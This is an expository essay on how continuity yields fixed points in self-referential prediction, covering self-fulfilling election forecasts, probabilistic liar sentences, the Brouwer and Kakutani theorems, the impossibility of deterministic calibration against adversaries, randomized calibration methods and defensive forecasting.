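# How continuity resolves self-reference in calibrated forecasting, logical induction, probabilistic reflection and reflective oracles

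## Predictions that change what they predict, and when a correct one exists

Some predictions affect whether they come true. A rumour that a bank will fail can cause the failure by leading depositors to withdraw their money. Social scientists call such a prediction self-fulfilling. They call a prediction self-defeating if it makes itself false, as when a navigation service forecasts light traffic on a road and draws enough drivers to fill it. In both cases, we can define a map from each possible forecast to the outcome that would follow its publication. A forecast remains correct after it has had its effect if it is a fixed point of this map, meaning a value that the map sends to itself.

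Logic contains a sharper form of the same problem. Consider a sentence that is true exactly when a reasoner gives it a probability below one half. A probability below one half makes the sentence true, and any other probability makes it false, so no probability seems right. Researchers in statistics, mathematical logic and the theory of computation have developed theories of such cases. Several of these theories use a similar technique, which is to remove a sudden jump in how the outcome depends on the prediction and then apply a theorem that guarantees a fixed point. The technique is easiest to follow in election forecasting, where social scientists first used it.

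### The election forecast that moves votes

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that statistics and economic theory could not make economic forecasting possible. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace his pessimism to one problem, which is that a forecast with enough authority and reach changes economic activity and therefore the quantity being predicted. Morgenstern thought this problem undermined predictions about society in general.

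The formal answer came in two papers published in 1954. Grunberg and Modigliani studied price forecasts in *The Predictability of Social Events*, and Herbert Simon studied election forecasts. An election forecast can produce a bandwagon effect, where voters move towards the candidate it shows ahead, or an underdog effect, where they move towards the one it shows behind. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which change nothing because the forecaster does not publish them, from public ones, and asked when a public prediction could still come true.

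An invented example suggests that a correct forecast may exist even when publishing it changes the result. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if the published forecast put her at 50%, and she loses a quarter of a point for each point the forecast rises above that. If a pollster publishes 60%, she wins 57.5%. If he allows for this effect and publishes 57.5%, she wins a little over 58.1%. But if he publishes 58%, she loses two points and wins 58%, as forecast.

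In general, let f be the published share, between 0 and 1, and let R(f) be the share that the candidate then receives. The 1954 result is that if R is continuous, so that small changes in the forecast never produce a sudden change in the result, then some forecast f satisfies R(f) = f. The proof needs only the intermediate value theorem. Let g(f) = R(f) − f. The result must lie between 0 and 1, so g(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) ≤ 0. Since R is continuous, g is too, and a continuous function that goes from a non-negative to a non-positive value must be zero somewhere on the way. At that f, R(f) = f. The argument holds for any continuous R, whether voters follow the forecast or defy it, and however strongly they react.

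The proof shows that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, notes that the 1954 work did not address how to find one. If the forecast is a single number and R is known, the forecaster can test the midpoint of the interval, keep the half in which g changes sign, and repeat. Twenty halvings find a correct forecast to within a millionth. The hard part is knowing R. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that R includes how far people will believe the forecast, and that each degree of belief has its own correct prediction. If the reaction in the example were half as strong because only half of the voters trusted the pollster, a forecast of 58% would produce a result of 59%, and the correct forecast would be about 58.9%.

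A forecaster who can publish repeatedly may not need to know R. In the example, the pollster who always publishes the last result goes from 60 to 57.5, then 58.125, then about 57.97, and his error shrinks by a factor of four each time. The method works there because the result moves by less than the forecast does. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner present a similar theorem for machine learning, which says that repeatedly retraining a model converges to a stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. How weak the response must be depends on the curvature and smoothness of the loss function. If the response is stronger, the corrections can overshoot forever, even though a correct forecast exists.

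In Palacio-Vera's model, the public does the adjusting. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, "hermits" do the opposite, and both revise their expectations after an error. With a significant share of hermits, the group eventually settles at an equilibrium that does not depend on the forecast, and a forecaster who predicts that equilibrium turns out to be right even without knowing how many people believed the forecast. In a group of only trackers, any forecast comes true if everybody believes it.

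There can also be several correct forecasts, and some are much worse than others. Let f be the published probability that a bank survives the year, and suppose that confidence helps the bank, so that its actual chance of survival is 3f² − 2f³. The correct forecasts are then 0, 1/2 and 1. A forecast of 0 or 1 predicts the outcome perfectly. A forecast of 1/2 gives the bank an even chance of survival and has an expected squared error of 1/4, the largest of any forecast. Perdomo proves that a predictor can be right on average under every bounded test of its forecasts and still have the largest possible expected squared error among the alternatives, because the tests check only whether forecast and outcome match.

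Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, studied Grunberg and Modigliani's question in a richer model, one of general exchange under uncertainty. He found that a statistically correct public prediction may not exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. Grunberg (1986), in *Predictability and Reflexivity*, still held that in most cases of self-defeating prediction at least one correct prediction exists "conceptually", which is a fair statement of what the theorem shows.

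### Can a finite electorate react continuously?

A vote share among N voters is a whole number divided by N, so as the forecast rises, the share either stays the same or jumps. This means R cannot be continuous unless it is constant. In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert argued that Simon therefore had no right to treat the variables as continuous. Aubert also denied that pure mathematics could establish facts about society, including facts about what is possible. He thought the proof was redundant because experience already shows that a published election forecast can come true.

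Another critique from that year, *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982), argues instead that Simon's argument depends mainly on assumptions about society that the mathematics does not supply, and therefore fails against those who hold that social science differs in kind from physics. Simon replied in the same issue of *Inquiry* and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997). In a letter to the *Times Higher Education Supplement*, *In short*, Barrow (1998) repeated that Brouwer's theorem, the general result behind the proof, does not apply to discrete systems such as choices. He was answering Steven Durlauf, who had written in a review of Barrow's book *Impossibility* that this objection missed the point.

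The objection is correct about the theorem, but how much it matters depends on how the voters' switching points are spread. Suppose that at most one voter changes sides at any given forecast. Let f\* be the least upper bound of the forecasts f for which R(f) ≥ f. Some forecasts at f\* or arbitrarily close below it satisfy this inequality, but none above f\* do. The result therefore passes from one side of f\* to the other there, and since only one voter can switch at that point, R(f\*) differs from f\* by at most 1/N, or one vote. In an electorate of millions, f\* is for practical purposes a fixed point.

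When many voters share a switching point, however, every forecast can be far off. Suppose that one voter in five supports the candidate only if the forecast puts her below 50%, so that she wins 60% of the vote after any such forecast and 40% after any other. Every forecast is then wrong by at least ten points. The same would be true in an infinitely large electorate that reacted this way. In practice, then, Simon's argument requires that no large bloc switches at the same forecast, and a finite electorate can meet that condition well enough.

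Forecasting an average also restores exact continuity. If each voter's chance of supporting the candidate varies continuously with the forecast, so does the candidate's expected share of the vote, even with only one voter. The theorem then applies to the expected share without approximation, though the actual share will still vary around it. Perdomo interprets the 1954 guarantee in this averaged form, as equality between the expected outcome and the expected forecast.

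Aubert's complaint about mathematics and facts seems right too, within limits. The theorem proves that a correct forecast exists if the response is continuous, but whether voters respond continuously has to be tested with polls and experiments. The theorem still refutes Morgenstern's stronger claim that influencing the outcome is enough to make a forecast false.

### The probabilistic liar sentence

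In logic, a sentence is either true or false, so if its truth depends on the probability assigned to it, it must switch between true and false all at once. Let P be the rule by which a reasoner, human or mechanical, assigns probabilities to sentences. A probabilistic liar sentence with threshold p is a sentence L that is true exactly when P(L) is below p. It is named after the ancient liar sentence, "this sentence is false".

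An English sentence can refer to itself with the words "this sentence". Formal arithmetic has no such phrase, but the diagonal lemma, which grew out of Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness proof, gives the same effect. Every formula is assigned a code number. If n is the code of a formula with one free variable, let d(n) be the code of the sentence obtained by replacing that variable with the number n. Arithmetic can express d because it is a mechanical operation on numbers. For any property B that the language can express, let m be the code of the formula "d(x) has property B". Replacing x with m gives the sentence "d(m) has property B", which we call L. By definition, d(m) is the code of the sentence obtained by putting m into formula number m, and that sentence is L. So arithmetic proves that L holds if and only if the code of L has property B. If the language contains a symbol for P, then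 B can be the property of being the code of a sentence with probability below 0.8, which makes L a probabilistic liar sentence with threshold 0.8. Banning the phrase "this sentence" would therefore not remove the liar, because any language that can express basic arithmetic and the reasoner's probabilities already contains it.

Suppose a reasoner tries to give L the right probability. If she gives it 0.5, she can check that 0.5 is below 0.8, so L is true and its probability should be 1. If she moves to 1, L is false and its probability should be 0. At 0, L is true again. The jump map describes these corrections by sending every probability below the threshold to 1 and every other probability to 0.

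The jump map has no fixed point when its threshold p is strictly between 0 and 1. It sends every probability below p to 1, which is above p, and every other probability to 0, which is below p, so it never sends a probability to itself. Its graph passes from above the diagonal to below it without touching it, which a continuous curve cannot do. An opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome can apply the same rule to defeat any deterministic forecaster.

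The reasoner knows her own probability and the threshold, and these two numbers determine whether L is true, so she cannot justify staying at 0.5 by pleading ignorance. For her to have a stable answer, either the rule connecting her probability to the outcome must change or the answer must meet a weaker standard.

### Two repairs

The simplest change is to replace the jump by a steep line. Choose a small width δ (at most 0.4 here, so that the line fits between 0 and 1). Let the outcome value be 1 for probabilities up to 0.8 − δ/2 and 0 for probabilities from 0.8 + δ/2 upwards, and let it fall in a straight line between these points. On the line, a probability x goes to (0.8 + δ/2 − x)/δ. For a fixed point this must equal x, which gives

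x = (0.8 + δ/2)/(1 + δ).

The fixed point is about 0.773 for δ = 0.1 and about 0.797 for δ = 0.01. Its distance from the threshold of 0.8 is 0.3δ/(1 + δ), so it approaches the threshold as δ shrinks and the line gets steeper.

An intermediate outcome value such as 0.773 makes sense as the chance of an event, though not as the truth value of an ordinary sentence. Suppose an instrument reads the reasoner's probability with an error that is equally likely to take any value between −δ/2 and δ/2, and the event happens if the reading is below 0.8. The sloping line then gives the chance of the event. When δ is 0.1, a reasoner who says 0.773 is correct, because the event then happens with chance 0.773. But the exact comparison is lost, since the event now depends on whether the slightly noisy reading is below 0.8 rather than on whether her probability is.

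Blurring creates a fixed point, but repeatedly applying the map may not reach it. With δ = 0.1, a reasoner who starts at 0.77, very near the fixed point, and always moves to the value the map returns will go to 0.8, then 0.5, then 1, and then alternate between 0 and 1. This happens because the line is so steep that it multiplies every error by ten. Repeatedly halving an interval that contains the fixed point still finds it.

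The other repair keeps the comparison sharp everywhere except at the threshold. It uses a set-valued map, which sends each point to a set of permitted points. A fixed point is then a point that belongs to the set it is sent to. Here the map permits only 1 below 0.8, only 0 above 0.8, and every value from 0 to 1 at 0.8. Since 0.8 lies in that range, it is a fixed point, and it is the only one.

Here too, an intermediate prediction requires a random outcome. If the reasoner says 0.8, the prediction is correct only if some device outside the original definition of L makes L true with a chance of exactly 0.8. The original definition ruled this out because it made L false at 0.8. The repair changes the definition at that one point to allow a random outcome, and the fixed point depends on this change.

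### The theorems of Brouwer and Kakutani

The intermediate value theorem and a little algebra are enough when only one number is at stake, but often a reasoner must settle many probabilities together because each outcome depends on all of them. Let A be true exactly when the probability of B is below 1/2, and let B be true exactly when the probability of A is at least 1/2. Neither sentence mentions itself, yet no pair of probabilities matches the resulting truth values. If A is true, B has a probability below 1/2 and so must be false, which requires the probability of A to be below 1/2. If A is false, B has a probability of at least 1/2 and so must be true, which requires the probability of A to be at least 1/2. Both cases are contradictory. Replacing the jump at each threshold with a sloping line makes the pair (1/2, 1/2) a fixed point. In larger systems, inspection may not find a solution,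 so a theorem is needed to guarantee that one exists.

Brouwer's theorem states that every continuous map from a non-empty, compact, convex set in a finite number of dimensions to itself has a fixed point. In finite dimensions, a set is compact if it is bounded and contains its own boundary. It is convex if it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. The possible assignments of probabilities to n sentences form such a set, an n-dimensional cube.

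If any one of the conditions is dropped, a fixed point may not exist. The real line is unbounded, and adding 1 moves every point on it. The interval from 0 to 1 without its endpoints is not closed, and halving every number in it leaves no point fixed because the only candidate, 0, is missing. A circle without its interior is compact but not convex, and a quarter turn moves every point on it. The jump map acts on a compact convex set and lacks only continuity.

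Kakutani's theorem (1941) is the counterpart for set-valued maps. If a map assigns to each point of a non-empty compact convex set in finite dimensions a non-empty convex subset of that set, and if the map has a closed graph, then some point belongs to its own assigned subset. *A few good choices* (2025) uses the theorem to prove that an economic equilibrium exists, and writes the conclusion as s ∈ ψ(s), where ψ is the map and s the fixed point. A closed graph means that if each yₙ belongs to ψ(xₙ), and xₙ approaches x while yₙ approaches y, then y belongs to ψ(x).

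The liar with threshold 0.8 shows why the theorem requires both a closed graph and convex values. As a set-valued map with one permitted value at each point, the jump map has convex values, but its graph is not closed, because it sends probabilities just below 0.8 to 1 and 0.8 itself only to 0. Closing the graph means also permitting 1 at 0.8. There is still no fixed point, because the only permitted values at 0.8 are then 0 and 1. Making that set convex adds every value in between, including 0.8, which is then a fixed point.

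Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg extended Kakutani's theorem to suitable infinite-dimensional spaces in the early 1950s. The extension is needed in logic because a formal language has infinitely many sentences, and a theory of their probabilities may have to assign all the values together.

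## Why no deterministic forecaster is calibrated against every adversary

No single probability for a liar sentence can be right, because the jump map has no fixed point. A weaker standard judges a forecaster by her record over many days. One day's weather can't refute a 70% chance of rain, but if it rains on only 400 of the thousand days when she says 70%, her forecasts are wrong. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events she gives a 30% probability happen in the long run. If she doesn't randomize, an opponent who can work out each forecast in advance can stop her from meeting this standard, even roughly.

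### The calibration score

On day t the forecaster states a number cₜ between 0 and 1. Let aₜ be 1 if it then rains and 0 if it does not. For each value x that she has used, let n(x) be the number of days on which she said x, and let ā(x) be the share of those days on which it rained. The gap at x is the distance between ā(x) and x. The calibration score after T days is the average gap, with each value weighted by how often she used it:

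K = Σ (n(x)/T) · |ā(x) − x|.

Suppose in 100 days she says 0.7 on 60 days, 48 of them rainy, and 0.2 on 40 days, 8 of them rainy. The gaps are 0.1 and 0, so K is 0.06. A forecaster is calibrated if K tends to zero as the number of days grows.

A low calibration score does not require much skill. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 1/2 is calibrated, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could predict each day's weather correctly. Calibration is still useful to people who act on forecasts. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, give the example of a traveller in a strange city who unpacks an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 70%. If the forecasts are calibrated, he can use this rule without studying the local forecaster's record.

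The score gives each distinct forecast its own bin, so it treats 0.5 and 0.5001 as unrelated. Ji and Gu (2026), in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration*, show that if the forecaster who always says 1/2 adds a tiny, different amount to each forecast, every day gets its own bin and her score rises from 0 to about 1/2.

### The opponent's rule

A Bayesian forecaster derives all her forecasts from one initial probability distribution by updating it on the evidence. Dawid (1982) proved that such a forecaster must assign probability 1 to being calibrated. He doubted that any forecaster could be calibrated whatever the weather did, and Oakes (1985) proved in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* that none can.

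In Oakes's construction, it rains with chance f(x) whenever the forecast is x, where f is a function without a fixed point. On the days with forecast x, the frequency of rain then tends to f(x), which differs from x. But the difference can be small, because Oakes used f(x) = x + 1/2 for x ≤ 1/2 and f(x) = 1 − x for x > 1/2. If a forecaster always says 0.501, the chance of rain is always 0.499, so the long-run frequency differs from her forecast by only 0.002.

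In a comment printed after Oakes's note, Dawid gave a simpler and far more damaging rule, under which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2. Vovk and Shafer (2005), in *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible*, trace the argument to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963. A deterministic forecaster derives each forecast from the past record by a fixed rule. An opponent who knows that rule can compute the forecast cₜ before choosing the outcome aₜ, and sets aₜ = 1 if cₜ < 1/2 and aₜ = 0 otherwise.

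1. Take any value x below 1/2 that she has used. It rained on every day with that forecast, so ā(x) = 1 and the gap is 1 − x, which is more than 1/2.
2. Take any value x of 1/2 or more that she has used. It never rained on those days, so ā(x) = 0 and the gap is x, which is at least 1/2.
3. K is an average of these gaps, with weights that add up to 1, so K is at least 1/2.
4. None of these steps depends on T, so K is at least 1/2 after every day, for ever.

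The best reply is to say 1/2 every day, which gives a score of exactly 1/2.

The opponent's rule is the jump map with threshold 1/2, which sends each forecast x to an outcome. The gap at x is the distance between x and that outcome. Each day is in effect a new liar sentence. The map has no fixed point, so every gap is positive, and the jump is high enough to keep the gaps from being small. Oakes's f also has no fixed point, but the distance between x and f(x) becomes arbitrarily small just above 1/2.

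A forecaster gives a 1/2 chance of rain on the first day and afterwards forecasts the share of past days on which it rained. If the first day is dry and the weather then alternates, her first five forecasts are 1/2, 0, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2, and she is wrong by at least 1/2 every day. A rival who noticed the pattern could predict this weather perfectly, but would do no better than she did against an opponent who knew the rival's rule.

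Since the opponent knows the forecaster's rule, he can simulate the whole contest and write down every day's weather before it begins. A sceptic who bets at the forecaster's odds could also get rich against this weather. In Vovk and Shafer's version, he bets on rain when the forecast is below 1/2 and against it otherwise, staking just enough to double his capital if he wins. These bets can never put him in debt, and he wins every day.

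Belot (2013), in *Failure of Calibration is Typical*, credits Mark Schervish with proving that every forecasting system fails on uncountably many such sequences. Belot strengthens this result with a game in which two players take turns extending a weather record by as many days as they like. One wants the forecaster to end up calibrated. The other applies the threshold rule on each of her turns until the average error, either on the days with forecasts below 1/2 or on the rest, exceeds 1/4. She can do this whatever the record so far, so the sequences on which the forecaster is calibrated form a meagre set, which is negligible in the topological sense.

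Failure can still be improbable. If a fair coin decides the weather, a forecaster who always says 1/2 is calibrated with probability one, even though the sequences on which she succeeds form a meagre set, which is small in the topological sense. Belot's result does, however, undermine the Bayesian's certainty, before seeing any data, that she will be calibrated.

### What the argument assumes

The argument works only if the forecaster is deterministic, the opponent can know the forecast before choosing the outcome, and the bins have sharp edges. In 1998, Foster and Vohra randomized the forecast, so the opponent could no longer know it in advance, because he cannot compute the result of a random draw. Later, Sham Kakade and Foster, and also Foster and Hart, kept the forecasts deterministic and dropped the sharp bins instead.

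Wider bins do not help if their edges stay sharp. Belot's game uses only two bins, with an edge at 1/2. Every forecast in the lower bin is too low and every forecast in the upper bin is too high, so the errors within a bin never cancel. If a single bin covered everything, a forecaster who alternated between 0.499 and 0.5 would pass the calibration test, because it would rain on half the days.

### Forecasts drawn at random

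Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, let the forecaster draw her forecast at random each day. Her opponent can be an adaptive adversary, who chooses each outcome using all earlier forecasts and outcomes. He also knows her method, including the odds of each forecast she might make today, but he must choose today's outcome without seeing today's draw. They proved that, whatever he does, she can make her score as small as she likes given enough days. Hart (2022), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, recalls that several journals rejected the paper without review because the result "cannot be true". The article appeared seven years after the 1991 technical report.

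Hiding the draw helps because it keeps the adversary from applying his threshold rule. Suppose she says 0.49 or 0.51 with equal chance. The rule requires rain after one forecast and dry weather after the other, but he doesn't know which one she drew. If he makes it rain with chance q, it will rain on about a share q of the 0.49 days and of the 0.51 days. Both forecasts are nearly right if q is near 1/2. If q is much higher, the record will soon show too much rain, and she can raise both forecasts.

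### Hart's minimax proof

Hart found a short proof of the theorem in 1995. He treats forecasting as a finite game of T days in which the forecaster chooses from the N evenly spaced values 1/(2N), 3/(2N), ..., (2N − 1)/(2N). The forecaster tries to minimize a score that the adversary tries to maximize.

Suppose first that she knows the adversary's strategy, including any randomization in it. Then each day she knows the chance of rain, pₜ, and can state the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds an error of at most 1/(2N) to her score, because every number between 0 and 1 is within that distance of a permitted value. The rest of the error comes from luck, since the number of rainy days will differ from the expected number.

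To bound the luck, we add up the differences aₜ − pₜ over the days on which she says d. Each difference has mean zero given the past, so the differences are uncorrelated and their variances add. Each variance is at most 1/4, so the expected square of the sum is at most a quarter of the expected number of such days. The expected size of the sum is then at most half the square root of that number. The total of these bounds over all N values is largest when she uses every value equally often, which gives ½√(NT). Dividing by T gives ½√(N/T), which is at most 1/(2N) once T is at least N³. Her expected score is therefore at most 1/N. With ten permitted values, her expected score is at most 0.1 after a thousand days.

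So far the forecaster has had to know the adversary's strategy, but von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 removes this requirement. In any finite two-player game where both sides may randomize, if one player has a reply to each of the other's strategies that achieves a certain expected score, she also has a single strategy that achieves it against all of them. The forecaster therefore has one random method that keeps her expected score to 1/N against every adversary. Inferring from "every strategy has a reply" that one reply works against every strategy is usually a fallacy. The inference is valid here because randomization makes the expected score linear in each player's odds and the set of mixed strategies convex. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem can be used to prove von Neumann's result, so this proof belongs with the fixed-point arguments even though no fixed point appears in it.

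### Two neighbouring forecasts

The minimax proof shows that a method exists without constructing it. Foster and Hart give one that is simple enough to carry out by hand. For each permitted forecast x, keep a running total G(x), the number of rainy days on which she said x minus the number there should have been, x·n(x). A positive total means too much rain at x. Let S be the sum of the squares of these totals. If she says c and the outcome is a, then S changes by

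2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)².

The last term is at most 1, so over T days these terms add at most T. This is negligible because S only has to be small relative to T², so we need to control just the other term.

Let the permitted values run from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/N. If some G(x) is zero, she forecasts that x and the term vanishes. Otherwise G(0) is positive, because the share of rainy days cannot be below 0, and G(1) is negative, because the share cannot be above 1. So there are two neighbouring values, c₁ < c₂, with G(c₁) positive and G(c₂) negative. She picks one of them at random, with probabilities chosen so that the expected value of G(c) is zero.

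Suppose the forecaster has said 0.4 on 40 days and it rained on 22, so G(0.4) = 22 − 16 = 6. She has said 0.5 on 30 days and it rained on 12, so G(0.5) = 12 − 15 = −3. She should now say 0.4 with probability 1/3 and 0.5 with probability 2/3. If it rains, the expected value of G(c)(a − c) is 2 × 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If it stays dry, it is −2 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. The adversary gains the same small amount whichever he chooses. If the two forecasts were 0.01 apart and had the same values of G, he would gain 0.02.

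Foster and Hart prove that the long-run score of this method tends to zero as the grid gets finer. A variant that uses average errors instead of total errors lowers the score to 1/(2N), the lowest possible on such a grid.

The method uses no knowledge of the weather. It only chooses forecasts so that new errors offset old ones, and Foster and Hart suggest "backcasting" as a better name for it. Perchet (2018) notes in *Approachability, Regret and Calibration implications and equivalences* that a forecaster who knows nothing can therefore pass for an expert who knows the true chances. Stricter tests of the same kind would not necessarily expose her, because Vovk and Shafer showed that randomized forecasts can withstand any betting strategy that a sceptic announces in advance, including strategies that test for more than calibration.

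### How fast the error can shrink

Papers usually count the total error, which is T times K. In Hart's proof N can grow like the cube root of T, so the total error grows no faster than T^(2/3). This is the right order of growth for a forecaster who only rounds the chance of rain. If the adversary picks each day's chance uniformly between 0 and 1, the forecaster uses each value on only about T/N days. Because of random variation in the outcomes, she then needs about N³ days to bring K down to about 1/N.

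A faster method has to use new days to repair old errors. *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (Dagan et al., 2024) gave the first such method, more than two decades after Foster and Vohra's bound. It reduces the problem to a game on a row of cells, which represent ranges of forecasts from low to high. The player representing the adversary points to an empty cell. The player representing the forecaster writes a plus there for too much rain or a minus for too little, and may also erase any plus to the right and any minus to the left. An erasure represents a repair. If it has rained too often on days with a given forecast, the forecaster can repeat that forecast on a day when the chance of rain is lower. A strategy that guarantees fewer signs left on the board also guarantees a smaller calibration error.

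Dagan and colleagues proved that the exponent could be lower than 2/3 but didn't say by how much. Dai and Fishelson (2026), in *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)*, gave the first explicit bound, T^0.66294. They show that if the number of surviving signs grows at most like n^α·t^β for n cells and t rounds, and ε = 1 − α − β is positive, then the calibration error grows at most like T to the power (2 + ε)/(3 + 2ε). Their strategy achieves an ε of about 0.034. Since ε is always below 1, the exponent this formula gives is always above 3/5.

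Independent tosses of a fair coin force a total calibration error of at least order √T. Qiao and Valiant raised the exponent from 1/2 to 0.528 in 2021, using an earlier version of the game with signs. Dagan and colleagues then raised it to 0.54389, using an adversary who fixes all the outcomes without seeing any forecasts. Ji and Gu cite no higher figure in their 2026 survey of the bounds, but they prove that the corresponding rate for smooth calibration, which pools nearby forecasts, is √T.

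The true exponent for ordinary calibration therefore lies between 0.544 and 0.663. Ignoring constant factors, these limits correspond to average gaps of about 0.002 and 0.0095 after a million days. The old bound gives 0.01, so the recent progress matters more for theory than for any forecaster's record. Like Hart's proof, the new methods use the minimax theorem, which gives no efficient algorithm, but Dai and Fishelson credit Zhang with a polynomial-time forecaster whose exponent is also below 2/3.

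### If the adversary sees the draw

All these guarantees fail if the adversary learns today's forecast before he chooses today's outcome. He can then apply the threshold rule to the number she has drawn. The four steps above still hold, so K is at least 1/2 whatever odds she used. In the example with 0.4 and 0.5, he would make it rain after a forecast of 0.4 and keep it dry after 0.5. The expected value of G(c)(a − c) would then be 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 = 2.2 instead of 0.2.

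Randomizing does not help a pollster who publishes a forecast before the vote, because voters react to the number he prints, not to the odds with which he chose it. It does not solve the liar sentence L either. If a reasoner draws her probability for L at random, L is true exactly when the number drawn is below the threshold, so L corresponds to an adversary who sees the draw. A sentence that depended only on her odds, such as one that is true exactly when her average draw is below 1/2, would correspond to an adversary who does not see the draw, and she could be calibrated over a long series of such sentences.

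Foster and Hart use "leakiness" to mean that forecasts stay calibrated even when the opponent sees them first. Random forecasts checked with sharp bins lack this property, but deterministic forecasts can have it if the share of each forecast that counts towards a bin varies continuously with the forecast.

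## Forecasting against continuous tests

A deterministic forecaster can pass every test that varies continuously with her forecast, even if her opponent sees the forecast before choosing the weather. The shortest proof replaces the test with a person who bets against her. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer set out this game in *Defensive Forecasting* (2005).

### The game and its theorem

Imagine a ticket that pays 1 if it rains and nothing if it stays dry. Each day has three moves.

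1. A sceptic announces a continuous function S, where S(c) is the number of tickets he will buy if the price is c. If S(c) is negative, he sells tickets.
2. The forecaster names a number c between 0 and 1, which is both her probability of rain and the price of a ticket.
3. The weather is revealed. Let a be 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not.

The sceptic's capital changes by S(c)(a − c). An opponent may choose the weather after seeing both S and c. The theorem is that the forecaster can always name a price c that keeps the sceptic's capital from growing, whatever weather the opponent chooses.

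The proof uses the fact that a continuous function on an interval has the same sign everywhere if it is never zero. This leaves three cases. If S(c) = 0 for some c, she names that price and the sceptic makes no bet. If S is positive at every price, she names 1. The sceptic then pays 1 each for tickets worth at most 1, so his change in capital, S(1)(a − 1), is zero or negative. If S is negative at every price, she names 0. The sceptic then gives tickets away, so his change in capital, S(0)·a, is again zero or negative.

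The price she names is a fixed point of the map that sends c to c + S(c), or to the nearest end of the interval if c + S(c) falls outside it. This map is continuous, so such a point exists. The map leaves c in place only if S(c) is zero, if c is 1 and the sceptic is still buying, or if c is 0 and he is still selling. The weather does not appear in the map, so the opponent can make it depend discontinuously on the price. In the election theorem the outcome had to respond continuously to the forecast, whereas here only the test has to.

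Suppose it has rained on 6 more days than forecast among the days when the forecaster said 0.4, and on 3 fewer among the days when she said 0.5. The sceptic offers to buy 6 tickets at any price up to 0.4 and to sell 3 at any price from 0.5 upwards. Between those prices, the number he buys is S(c) = 6 − 90(c − 0.4), where a negative number means he sells. If she said 0.45, he would buy 1.5 tickets and gain 0.825 if it rained. If she said 0.4 + 6/90, or about 0.467, S would be zero, so he would trade no tickets and gain nothing.

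Now suppose he buys 6 tickets at any price below 0.5 and sells 3 at any price of 0.5 or more. S then jumps from 6 to −3 without ever equaling zero. If she names a price below 0.5 and it rains, he gains 6(1 − c), which is more than 3. If she names a price of 0.5 or more and it stays dry, he gains 3c, which is at least 1.5. An opponent who chooses the weather after seeing her forecast can therefore ensure that he gains at least 1.5 every day.

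Replacing the jump with a very steep line is enough to protect her. If S falls from 6 to −3 between 0.499 and 0.5, it is zero at about 0.49967. But she must compute that price precisely, because an error of 0.0001 already leaves him a bet of 0.9 tickets. Vovk and colleagues find the root by repeatedly halving the interval, which also leads to 1 or 0 when S has no root.

### What the sceptic can test

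The sceptic starts with a capital of 1 and must never risk going into debt. If the forecasts are the true probabilities, the chance that his capital ever reaches C is at most 1/C, so a large gain is evidence against them. Jean Ville proved a converse for forecasts that come from a probability distribution. If the distribution gives an event a probability below ε, some betting strategy turns the initial capital of 1 into more than 1/ε whenever the event happens. Bets can therefore express any statistical test of such forecasts. The forecasting theorem covers only continuous betting strategies, but Vovk and colleagues conjecture that every natural result of classical probability theory leads to one. In their method, called defensive forecasting, they write a law of probability as a continuous betting strategy and then make forecasts that defeat it.

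Passing a test guarantees only what the test checks. A sceptic who checks whether the number of rainy days matches the sum of the forecasts has a stake that does not depend on c. The forecaster defeats him by saying 1 whenever there have been more rainy days than the forecasts predicted, and 0 whenever there have been fewer. Suppose she says 1 and it stays dry, then says 0 and it rains, and this pattern repeats forever. She is certain and wrong every day, but she passes the test because the two totals never differ by more than 1.

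To test calibration near a value x, the sceptic uses a bump, a continuous function I that equals 1 at x and falls to 0 a short distance away. At each price he buys ε·I(c) tickets for each unit of his current capital, so that on each day his capital is multiplied by 1 + ε·I(c)(a − c). Let N be the sum of I(c) over all days, which roughly counts the days with forecasts near x. If his capital never exceeds C, then taking logarithms and using ln(1 + z) ≥ z − z² for |z| ≤ 1/2 gives

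Σ I(c)(a − c) / N ≤ ln C/(εN) + ε.

The left side is the average excess of rain on those days. A strategy with −ε in place of ε detects a shortage of rain in the same way.

The sceptic can run many such strategies at once by dividing his capital among them, and his total stake is still continuous. Suppose he uses 21 bumps spread over the interval, each with both signs, and divides his capital equally among the resulting 42 accounts. The forecaster keeps the total from growing, so no account can grow to more than 42 times its initial value. With ε = 0.05 and N = 1,500, the bound is then about 0.1. The stake has to be continuous only in c, so the bumps may also depend in any way on what is known before the forecast. If they depend on the barometer reading, for example, she has to be calibrated separately on days when the pressure is falling.

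In the limit of small ε, and with bell-shaped bumps of width σ, the stake at price c becomes proportional to

Σ (aᵢ − cᵢ) · exp(−(c − cᵢ)²/4σ²),

where the sum runs over past days. She therefore looks for a forecast around which her past errors cancel, with the errors of similar forecasts counting most. Vovk and colleagues ran this method on 1,000 simulated tosses of a fair coin. Its forecasts were almost indistinguishable from those of Laplace's rule, which essentially forecasts the past frequency. They then added 1,000 zeros and 1,000 ones. The method's forecasts fell fairly quickly after the first change, while Laplace's rule would still give about 0.25 at the end of the zeros. On the way back up, the forecasts hesitated around 0.5.

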